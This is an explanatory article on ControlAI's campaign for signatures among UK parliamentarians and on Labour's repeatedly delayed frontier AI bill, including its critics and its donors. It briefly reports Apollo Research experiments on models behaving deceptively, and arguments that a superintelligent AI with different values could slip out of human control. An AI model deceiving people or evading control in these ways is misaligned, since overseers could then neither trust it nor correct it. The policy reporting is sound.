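# ControlAI's campaign on superintelligence in the UK Parliament and Labour's delayed frontier AI bill

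## Labour's promise to regulate frontier AI and its delays under Starmer

The Labour Party won the United Kingdom's general election of July 2024 with a manifesto promise to regulate, by law, the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. Keir Starmer then governed for two years without introducing a bill to do so, and by early December 2026 his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, had not introduced one either. The nonprofit ControlAI has campaigned over the delay. Since late 2024 its staff have briefed members of both Houses of Parliament and asked them to sign a statement calling on the government to keep its promise. ControlAI also wants a ban on developing superintelligence, which goes further than Labour's promise. The dispute is therefore also about how dangerous AI could become, but a politician can have a firm view on the late bill without having settled that question.

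### Frontier AI, superintelligence and the body that tests models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes these models from conventional tools because they can serve many purposes instead of one. This makes them hard to fit into Britain's system of sector regulators. The previous Conservative government left AI to those regulators and their existing powers, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained during the 2024 campaign. A medicines regulator can judge an AI tool that reads scans, but it is much less clear who should judge a model that can read scans, write software and explain virology, before anyone has decided what to use it for. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published by the think tank of former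 Labour prime minister Tony Blair, argued that frontier models may need a more centralised approach, and that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to deal with AI.

Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks. It has no settled legal definition. In *AI safety*, a briefing from the House of Commons Library, Parliament's research service, Rough (2026) called it hypothetical and noted continuing debate over whether it is possible and whether people could control it. The claim that advanced AI poses an extinction risk, meaning that it could kill all humans, stems from the doubt about control. According to this argument, a system that had greater intellectual capacity than people and did not share their values could act in ways that threaten humanity's existence, and people might be unable to stop it.

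Some of those who give this warning build the technology. In City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, cited Nobel laureates, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies. The same article quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI on a worst case of "lights out for us all". These warnings do not include a probability, and Rough recorded continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

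Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Rough, it was the first state-sponsored organisation in the world to work on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest, and its main job is to test new frontier models for harmful capabilities before and after release. It relies on the companies' consent. Leading developers gave Sunak's government voluntary commitments on testing, which are not legally binding. In November 2026 the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation.

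The government needs an Act of Parliament to turn such a commitment into a legal duty. Ministers often consult on their plans first, then usually announce the bill in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Westminster Watch* (2026), the speech sets out what the government intends to pass before the session ends. A minister then introduces the bill in one House, both Houses debate and amend it, and the monarch gives assent. A government can introduce a bill that the speech did not list, but it also controls most of the Commons timetable, so an omission from the speech matters a great deal to people who want a law.

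### From "binding regulation" to "appropriate legislation"

Labour's manifesto made the pledge in a single sentence of *Kickstart economic growth*, its chapter on the economy. To make AI safe, the party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, along with a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The same chapter also promised to clear planning barriers to data centres and, just before the AI pledge, to create a new office to help regulators speed up approvals. Labour thus presented the regulation of a few firms as part of its programme for growth.

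The commitment was softer by the time the King read out the new government's programme on 17 July 2024. Ministers would now "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which would impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models. In the official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the titles of planned bills appear in square brackets after most of the legislative promises, but no title follows the AI sentence. Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), counted more than 35 new bills and noted that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific AI law.

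The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?*, noted press speculation about an AI bill just before the speech, but found only two mentions of AI in the accompanying briefing notes. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that the government had pulled the bill at the last minute, for undisclosed reasons. If that is right, the hesitation began in Labour's second week in office, six months before Donald Trump returned to the White House.

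### The short bill that Peter Kyle described

The government published no draft of the bill, so its likely content has to be inferred from what ministers and reporters said about it. Peter Kyle, technology secretary from July 2024, had outlined the core of it in opposition. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, he said in February 2024 that Labour would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their testing data. He returned to the idea at London Tech Week in June 2024 (the date is from *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*, by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis). He said Labour would put the existing voluntary code for frontier AI on a statutory footing and make the companies release their safety data.

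In office, he added the institute to the plans for the bill. Tech Monitor reported in November 2024 that the bill would take it out of his department and make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

Kyle wanted to keep the bill small. The trade magazine Computing reported that he told technology firms it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster slang for a bill to which everybody adds extra measures. In December 2024 he told MPs that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing under the law than under the voluntary arrangement (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). Bird & Bird pointed out that the European Union's AI Act has a far broader scope.

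The accounts leave open whether companies would have had to share test data or hand over the model itself. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* described the plan in early 2025 as a duty to hand over the model. That would be much the stronger duty, because the institute could look for problems the company had missed or had not wanted to find, instead of relying on evidence the company had gathered about its own product. Without a published text, nobody outside government could tell which duty ministers had chosen, or whether they had decided. Kyle did not mention, in these remarks, any power to stop the release of a model that failed testing. For those who fear that AI could cause human extinction, it was a modest bill, whose main effect would have been to hold companies to promises they had already made.

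### A consultation that never came, and the Trump administration

On 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech, Kyle said that the government would "shortly launch a consultation" on its proposals. More than a year later, Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, was still waiting for it. Her PoliticsHome article *The stakes are too high* (2025) records what ministers had said, including Kyle's warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

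Kyle gave his first timetable at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, the day after the American presidential election. He said the voluntary agreement was "working, it's a good code", and that a law to make such agreements binding would come within the next year. Reports differ on the final deadline. According to the Financial Times text reposted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, he promised to put the bill before MPs in the current parliament, which could run until 2029. Tech Monitor reported that he had promised it for the parliamentary session that ended in spring 2026. The government missed both the one-year target and the end of the session.

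The government first postponed the bill early in 2025. Computing reported that it had delayed the bill until the summer because it wanted to align itself with the new American administration and feared a backlash from it. Other decisions at the time seemed to support this explanation. In February the UK and the US both refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, an article from Queen Mary University of London, described the UK's refusal as widely seen as an about-face, given Labour's earlier plans, and noted that media reports attributed it to a wish to avoid American tariffs.

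The government's official line on Paris was different. According to the Law Gazette, a spokesperson complained that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Taken at face value, this explanation means that Britain wanted a tougher text, while America wanted a weaker one.

American pressure is a persuasive explanation for early 2025, when Trump's inauguration, the Paris refusal, the renaming of the institute and the postponement all came close together. It does not explain July 2024, when Joe Biden was president. It is also an odd explanation, because the bill Kyle described would have legally required companies to do only what they had already agreed to do. Washington may have objected in principle to a foreign statute aimed at a handful of mostly American firms, whatever the burden, but that is conjecture.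 The press accounts of the delay do not establish that American officials ever asked for one.

### Copyright enters the bill

In June 2025 the Guardian, quoting Kyle, reported that the government would replace its planned short bill with a more extensive one that dealt with copyright as well as safety. Kyle had earlier ruled out a bill loaded with extra measures, and copyright was the largest addition. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* described the change as a delay of at least a year. Anonymous sources said the bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which they thought might come in May 2026.

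Copyright entered the debate through a different bill. In 2025, members of the House of Lords tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to address AI companies' practice of training models on writing, pictures and music that other people own. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) describes how peers kept proposing amendments, most importantly one that would have made developers disclose their use of copyrighted work, and how frustration grew inside government. Ministers could respond to peers who wanted immediate rules by promising a comprehensive law later. That promise also tied the testing of frontier models to a largely unrelated dispute between the technology and creative industries. This explains the year's delay after June 2025 well, but not the delay in the eleven months before.

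That summer Patrick Vallance, the science minister, said the government remained committed to AI legislation, in a sentence that, as Olney quoted it, was the same one Kyle had used a year earlier. Olney had also asked the department in a written question when it would publish a consultation on frontier AI. The answer described departments "working proactively with regulators" and gave no date. A department with an agreed draft could have answered easily. The reply therefore suggests, though it does not prove, that ministers had failed to agree on a text. It is hard to see what else would have stopped them from consulting on two or three proposals that Kyle had been describing in public since before the election.

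### Liz Kendall and the 2026 King's Speech

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. Olney urged her to put the institute on a statutory footing and give it regulatory powers, and Miotti complained to City AM that there was "still no bill in sight". In October the government instead announced "sandboxes" for AI. The UK government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals* described these as controlled trials in which officials switch off or adjust particular regulations for a limited time.

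Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), crediting Tom Bristow of Politico, reported that Kendall had all but confirmed early in December that there would be no AI bill. Ministers now hoped to deal with AI harms through online safety law. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gave them the power to amend the Online Safety Act in relation to AI, as Osborne Clarke noted in its *Regulatory Outlook*. Rough described the power as aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, and found in October 2026 that the government had not yet used it. The power is a poor substitute for the promised bill, because illegal content is a problem of how people use AI products, whereas the pledge concerned whether companies develop the most powerful models safely.

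The King opened the new session on 13 May 2026 with the speech that anonymous sources had pointed to in June 2025, but it contained no AI bill and did not mention artificial intelligence. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission conspicuous after Labour's repeated commitments. The accompanying notes, *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), do mention AI, under a Regulating for Growth Bill that would write the sandbox idea into law. Ministers could temporarily relax existing rules, under safeguards, to let companies try out new products, and could make the change permanent if the trial went well. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*, reported that industry groups welcomed this but still wanted to know what the wider rules would be.

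Growth is the best-documented explanation, since the government set out the policy in its own documents. In January 2025 Starmer launched an AI Opportunities Action Plan that, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, made little mention of safety. In the notes to the 2026 speech, the government put AI's contribution to the economy in 2025 at £11.8 billion and warned that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI startups were thinking of moving abroad, partly because of regulatory complexity. But Labour had not promised to regulate those startups. A law that covered only a handful of frontier developers, and was no stricter than what they had already accepted, would have cost a small British firm very little. The wish for growth explains why ministers gave their time to a bill that loosens rules, but it does not show that the short bill would have harmed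 growth. Kyle, who designed the short bill to be harmless, evidently thought it would not.

Starmer left office that summer. On 23 July, when *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) assessed the change of prime minister, the manifesto pledge was two years old and there was still no bill.

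## ControlAI's statement and how it won its signatures

The overdue bill gave ControlAI an easy thing to ask for. A Labour MP who wanted binding rules on frontier AI could ask the government to keep Labour's manifesto promise, and a member of another party could do the same without endorsing the rest of its platform.

ControlAI is a small organisation founded by Andrea Miotti, its chief executive. Its *About Us* page lists nine staff, including Miotti. In the UK it is a private company limited by guarantee, a form common among nonprofits because it has no shareholders. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity and does not have to name its donors publicly. The page names no funders, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a donor has a stake in the campaign's outcome.

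ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out a two-step strategy. Staff first design policies to prevent the development of superintelligence. They then brief everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and try to persuade each to take a position on those policies. The policies include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research, as well as a licensing system for advanced AI. ControlAI wants individual countries to adopt such rules first and then press for a treaty.

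Lawmakers' positions have to be public because other lawmakers can then see them, which makes the next signature easier to get. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises strategies that depend on winning a limited number of influential posts, because organisations with the same goal end up competing for them in secret. The text that ControlAI presented to British parliamentarians did not mention any of the policies in the plan.

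### What the signatories put their names to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". It refers to a one-sentence declaration that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023, but omits the declaration's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Read literally, the paragraph commits signatories only to the claim that these people said this, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it. Few politicians, though, would expect the public to read it so narrowly.

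Journalists have confused the two texts. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, a republished Epoch Times article, corrects an earlier version which said that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign, when they had signed the 2023 declaration.

In the second paragraph, the signatories say in their own voice that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, boosts growth, innovation and public services, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The claim about security is the strongest in the text, because the wording is "would" rather than "could". The paragraph does not define superintelligence. ControlAI's plan describes it as "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", while its homepage, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, describes it as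 more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A signatory who had in mind a system somewhat better than human experts was making a much broader claim than one who had read either definition.

The request is in the third paragraph, which argues that the UK can secure the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise" of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. The statement does not call for a ban or specify what the regulation should contain, so even the short bill that Peter Kyle described would have met the request in full.

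ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. Its homepage shows a call for prohibition above the number of British lawmakers who support the "campaign on preventing extinction risk from AI", so a visitor could easily conclude that all of them favour a ban. ControlAI has asked for more in other countries than in the UK. Its statement for Germany calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, although the posted text names Canada as the country that should negotiate it, apparently a leftover from another version.

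Some signatories do agree with ControlAI about a ban. In December 2025, a Labour supporter of the statement argued for one in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. The article called for the promised bill to make "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", with the AI Security Institute as the regulator that would monitor developers and enforce the ban. Its author had also signed a separate open letter for an international ban, and quoted ControlAI's statement only for its request that the government keep its promise.

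Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who signed the statement, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that success would mean investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". Ahmed presented that recognition as the aim of a campaign backed by more than 125 lawmakers, but the statement does not ask for it. Support for a ban has to be counted separately. In September 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back a ban.

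### From a cold email to a public position

ControlAI describes its method as a funnel with five stages: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, wrote the most detailed inside account of the early stages. She briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest were members of the devolved legislatures.

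In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez explained that she first looked for members who already had an interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to members with no known interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She followed up relentlessly when they did not answer, because she thought success depended on being at the top of an inbox at the right moment. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which other colleague might be interested.

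Two staff usually gave each briefing, which took about 45 minutes. They began by showing the member the 2023 declaration and letting them read the names of its signatories. If staff had opened by saying that AI could kill everyone, the member would have asked how, and a campaigner they had just met would have had to prove it. Staff then explained why the people building AI might be worried. Developers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing its abilities line by line, as programmers do with ordinary software, and they understand little of how the result works inside. Staff supported this with experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and with Kyle's own warning about losing control.

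Staff then argued that AI developers should not be exempt from regulation, since engineers have to show that a bridge can bear its load and drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it. They also brought newspaper cuttings, which members often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI had commissioned. In the poll, 79% of respondents supported a UK AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

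García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the members at these meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that it was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers had none, so hardly anyone had time to research the subject. Several members said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

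Parliamentarians' objections were reasonable. Some suspected company bosses of exaggerating the dangers to attract investment. ControlAI's staff answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up valuable shares to do so. One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop an unacceptable project. Others doubted that a state that could not keep videos of suicides off the internet could manage something as powerful as superintelligence. The staff's answer addresses the suspicion of greed but does not show that the warnings are correct. A member with no adviser on AI had little chance of testing them before deciding whether to sign.

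By February 2026 ControlAI had given more than 140 briefings. Staff had found that a member's party mattered less than personal background, such as training in computer science or a child who worked in technology. They had also learned to discuss practical steps earlier, after one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what a single member could do about such a large problem. They were also arguing more directly for a ban.

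ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement that advisers had told it no politician would accept, because it used the word "extinction". García Martínez treated signatures as the best evidence that a briefing had worked, since parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. A member who had signed could then write an article or speak in a debate, and eventually propose changes to the law.

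### How many signed, and who they were

The pilot campaign gathered more than 20 signatures in its first three months. The total reached 85 and then 90 in November 2025, and passed 100 in the second week of December. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, which Miotti wrote as Andrea (2026), put it at more than 110. By 5 May 2026 there were 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an assessment that the pseudonymous lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In August ControlAI's homepage still gave the total as "over 125", so the published total was no longer growing rapidly.

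The list of names that ControlAI displayed in May was slightly shorter, with 120 people after removing a duplicate entry for the Labour MP Kim Johnson. The shares below use that list and the size of each chamber at the start of May 2026. The figure for the Lords is an estimate because its membership changes with deaths, retirements and new appointments.

| Chamber | Names on the list | Members | Share |
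|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | about 750 | about 6% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Welsh Senedd | 9 | 60 | 15.0% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |

The assessment's figure of about 8.9% of all parliamentarians looks too high. With 125 signatories, it implies a total of about 1,404 members. Subtracting the 650 MPs leaves 754, a plausible size for the Lords alone. It seems lgonza and the co-author counted the 32 devolved signatories but left the 279 members of the devolved legislatures out of the total. If the Lords has 754 members, the correct figure is 6.6% for Westminster, or 7.4% for all five chambers.

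The devolved figures also went out of date on 7 May, two days after the count of 125, when Scotland and Wales held elections and the Senedd grew from 60 seats to 96. ControlAI's later totals do not separate sitting members from former ones.

The signatories come from across politics, including John McDonnell from the Labour left, Desmond Swayne from the Conservative right and all four Plaid Cymru MPs. Several have held offices that make their support more telling. Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI in Sunak's government, is supporting a law that government chose not to introduce. Lord Butler of Brockwell led the civil service as cabinet secretary, and Baroness Foster was first minister of Northern Ireland.

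One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, is a former Labour defence secretary with experience of nuclear weapons policy. But his profile at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, also lists him as an adviser to ControlAI (RUSI, *Lord Des Browne*), so his signature is weaker evidence that the briefings persuade outsiders. In a commentary for RUSI, Browne (2026) went well beyond the statement he signed, arguing that governments should be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

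### What the conversion rate leaves out

García Martínez reported in May 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. A year later, lgonza and the co-author put the rate at about 48.5%. The pitch may have improved, or the longer list of signatories may have reassured lawmakers, but the published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

The 48.5% figure covers only members who attended a briefing and did not already support the campaign. It excludes those who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting began. It also leaves out those who ignored ControlAI's emails or declined to meet, who were presumably less sympathetic on average than those who agreed. The figure therefore measures how well a briefing worked on members willing to attend one, and is weak evidence of how Parliament as a whole would respond.

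The excluded group seems to be large. The assessment counted just over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a single member who had not yet signed, a 48.5% rate would produce about 78 signatures, leaving 47 of the 125 unexplained. The assessment estimates that emails from members of the public directly produced only 5 to 10. This arithmetic is rough, because one meeting can include several members, but it suggests that many people signed without needing a full briefing to convince them.

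### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months was impressive, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns. They chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns that varied in method, size and political setting, and estimated each one's recruitment rate, staffing and initial advantages. ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 per person, with roughly three full-time staff on British parliamentary work. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, gained the support of 87 MPs in a year. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill that they considered the closest match, gained about 45 MPs and peers a year.

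ControlAI's lead shrinks in a like-for-like comparison, because its total includes members of devolved legislatures, while those two campaigns counted only members at Westminster. Its 93 Westminster signatories amount to about 70 a year, and its MPs alone to about 35, well below the People's Pledge. The efficiency ranking is also uncertain, because the assessment credited Zero Hour with one or two parliamentary staff. That gives Zero Hour between 22 and 45 signatures per person a year, a range that includes ControlAI's 31. The starting date also affects ControlAI's rates. ControlAI dates its British briefings from November 2024, but the assessment counts from December.

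Other comparisons are less informative because the campaigns asked for different things. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. Results UK, a development charity, counted members of informal parliamentary groups, and the Conservative Environment Network asked MPs to join a caucus with broad principles. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a faction of Conservative MPs who wrote open letters. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, a light commitment, but the campaign led to the Climate Change Act 2008. ControlAI's campaign had not led to a law, and the assessment acknowledged that many campaigns stall between winning support and changing policy.

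The assessment also said that ControlAI started without any of the advantages that helped the others, such as founders inside Parliament or existing public support. Very few legislators anywhere had spoken publicly about extinction from AI, but ControlAI could show members a poll with large majorities for regulation and point to a promise the governing party had already made. That promise made signing easier for Labour MPs in particular, so the assessment is only partly right to call the request demanding.

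Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors declared this "an obvious potential conflict of interest", published their figures and invited criticism. They also recommended that donors give ControlAI more money. Their figures do support a narrower finding, that a handful of staff with few contacts persuaded dozens of MPs and peers to sign a warning that Westminster insiders had thought no politician would sign.

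## The charge of lobbying by fear and the replies

ControlAI's critics object most to the word "extinction", which insiders expected to put politicians off. One of the most persistent critics is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies. In *About me*, Weiss-Blatt describes the newsletter AI Panic, launched in September 2023, as investigative journalism about hype and panic over AI. Weiss-Blatt also writes for the technology site Techdirt, and AI Panic has republished some of that work.

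Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt articles criticise a whole movement of "doomers". They discuss ControlAI mainly through Connor Leahy, whom Weiss-Blatt links to both ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, complained that a new documentary had presented Leahy as just another pessimistic expert. The documentary did not tell viewers that Leahy had doubted whether humanity would survive the decade, or mention *A Narrow Path*, a proposal that Weiss-Blatt attributes to Leahy and that calls for a 20-year pause in AI development.

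Weiss-Blatt made the general argument in a Techdirt article in December 2024: campaigners scare people, the fear builds support for strict regulation, and politicians who listened later regret it. The article's two examples were the European Union's AI Act, whose lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, later said that it may have set the bar too high, and SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. We can't learn much from either about Labour's promised bill, because the EU law covers far more than a handful of companies and SB 1047 never took effect, so it had no results to regret.

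Weiss-Blatt does distinguish ControlAI from more militant groups. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a co-founder of Stop AI, a Californian protest group. Weiss-Blatt argued that talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people, but told readers in a footnote not to confuse Stop AI with ControlAI.

### How frightening the message is

ControlAI does try to alarm people. In his Spectator article *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, Miotti described superintelligence as a spectre hanging over humanity and warned that AI systems are themselves becoming threats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI had worked with YouTube creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times the total views on ControlAI's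 own channel in 2025 and 2026. Miotti defended the approach by citing a "massive awareness gap with the public" and the number of people who now get their information from new media.

The statement for parliamentarians is much calmer and mentions extinction only as something experts have warned about. A member who had seen only the statement would have little idea how ControlAI talks on YouTube.

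Critics also suspect campaigners of choosing whatever message works. Ben's Bites, a technology newsletter, summarised an earlier article in which Weiss-Blatt accused two other groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, of testing phrases on different audiences. The groups found, for example, that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, made a similar complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. Crediting AI Panic, he described a large study by a British group in which warnings of extinction largely failed to move the public, while messages about AI in warfare, environmental damage, job losses and harm to children did better.

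This finding counts against part of the charge. If ControlAI only wanted the message that alarmed most people, it should have dropped extinction and talked about children. Ng said he strongly disagreed with people who sincerely fear extinction but respected their honesty, and he criticised only those who shop around for a message. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's own account. In spring 2026, according to Reletter's *AI PANIC* listing, the newsletter ran the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". If the warnings don't concern or mobilise the public, they are unlikely to be frightening it into supporting strict laws.

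Warnings of extinction might still work on politicians. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a sympathetic critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such warnings mobilise the public least but won over parliamentarians. This may be because members heard them in a long private meeting that opened with the names of famous scientists. By García Martínez's account, the briefing relied on authority at least as much as on fear, so it matters whether ControlAI represents those scientists fairly.

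### Expert warnings and polls

ControlAI writes on its homepage that "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The 2023 declaration put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war only as a priority. Somebody could agree with that and still think nuclear war far more likely, because a small chance of losing everyone may deserve as much attention as a larger chance of a lesser disaster. ControlAI turned a comparison of priorities into a comparison of risks, a mistake that the statement members signed avoids.

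A member who saw only the declaration's famous signatories would also not have learned how many experts doubt that the danger is near. An article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, and think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. An expert can hold that view and still worry about systems that do not exist yet, which are the subject of ControlAI's statement.

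Weiss-Blatt's best factual correction is to Leahy's remark that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. The remark is false as a general claim, because laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and competition already apply to AI, including in Britain. Britain does lack a legal power to test frontier models before release, and ControlAI's staff came closer to that point in briefings when they compared AI with bridges and medicines.

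ControlAI's polling is better supported. The sympathetic critic's post reports that 89% of Britons want an independent regulator with real enforcement powers, which is higher than the support for a regulator in ControlAI's own YouGov poll. It also reports that 84% worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. ControlAI's claim that regulation is popular therefore does not depend on one unusual poll. But people can want a regulator because of scams, deepfakes or distrust of large companies, so these answers are not evidence that the public fears extinction.

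### The donors

Weiss-Blatt estimates that the effective altruism movement has put $1.6 billion into organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many regard AI as one of the gravest dangers. Weiss-Blatt argues that the apparent grassroots concern comes from the top, mainly from three rich donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, drew on this research in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker associated with Moskovitz, objected.

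By Weiss-Blatt's own notes, about $780 million of the total is Open Philanthropy's funding, and another $674 million is money held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had received one very large cryptocurrency donation. Together these make up about nine tenths of the total. Holding money is different from spending it on campaigns, and neither figure measures ControlAI's budget.

Particle News' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI* names Tallinn as a backer of ControlAI, which links the group to this circle. ControlAI's *About Us* page names no funders, so it is unclear how much he gave or what share of the budget that represents. The claim that ControlAI depends on a few like-minded donors is therefore plausible but unproven, and ControlAI could settle it by publishing a list of its donors.

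Donors usually agree with the campaigns they pay for, so it is a weak objection that ControlAI's donors share its views. The funding would matter more if a politician heard the same warning from several groups and thought they had reached it independently, without knowing that they shared a donor. Weiss-Blatt has some evidence of coordination elsewhere in the movement. The Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. That grant does not show that anyone coordinates ControlAI's message.

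### Whether members examined what they signed

García Martínez describes members who knew little about AI and had few staff to research it, which supports the suspicion that many signed without much independent checking. But about two thirds of the lawmakers she had met by May 2025 did not sign. If fear from the briefing had overridden their judgement, more would probably have signed.

The scrutiny a signature needs depends on what it commits the member to. A Labour MP can ask the government to keep a manifesto promise without mastering the theory of superintelligence. Endorsing the statement's claim about security takes more thought, and supporting a ban takes more still. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* presents the earlier campaign as a way to raise awareness and build a coalition, after which staff could focus on the case for prohibition.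 This is a normal way to campaign, but members who signed the mild text should know that it was meant as a step towards prohibition.

### Present harms

Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* points to March 2023, when Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models and then did not observe it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act with discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information in mind. According to AlgorithmWatch, warnings about the future made these problems look small and let companies present themselves as the only ones able to control their creations. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) similarly accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions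 on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation.

These arguments fit companies better than they fit ControlAI, which wants to prohibit the technology that the largest companies are racing to build. A licensing system, which ControlAI also supports, could still favour big firms that can afford the paperwork. An independent campaign can also distract people unintentionally. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) blamed the press for an obsession with doomsday that hides what he considers a deadlier problem, the failure of public interest regulators.

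Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether reading about existential threats distracts people from present problems. It made readers more afraid of those threats, but they remained much more concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. The researchers concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. However, their study covers what people worry about, and a government with limited time for legislation can neglect problems that voters still care about.

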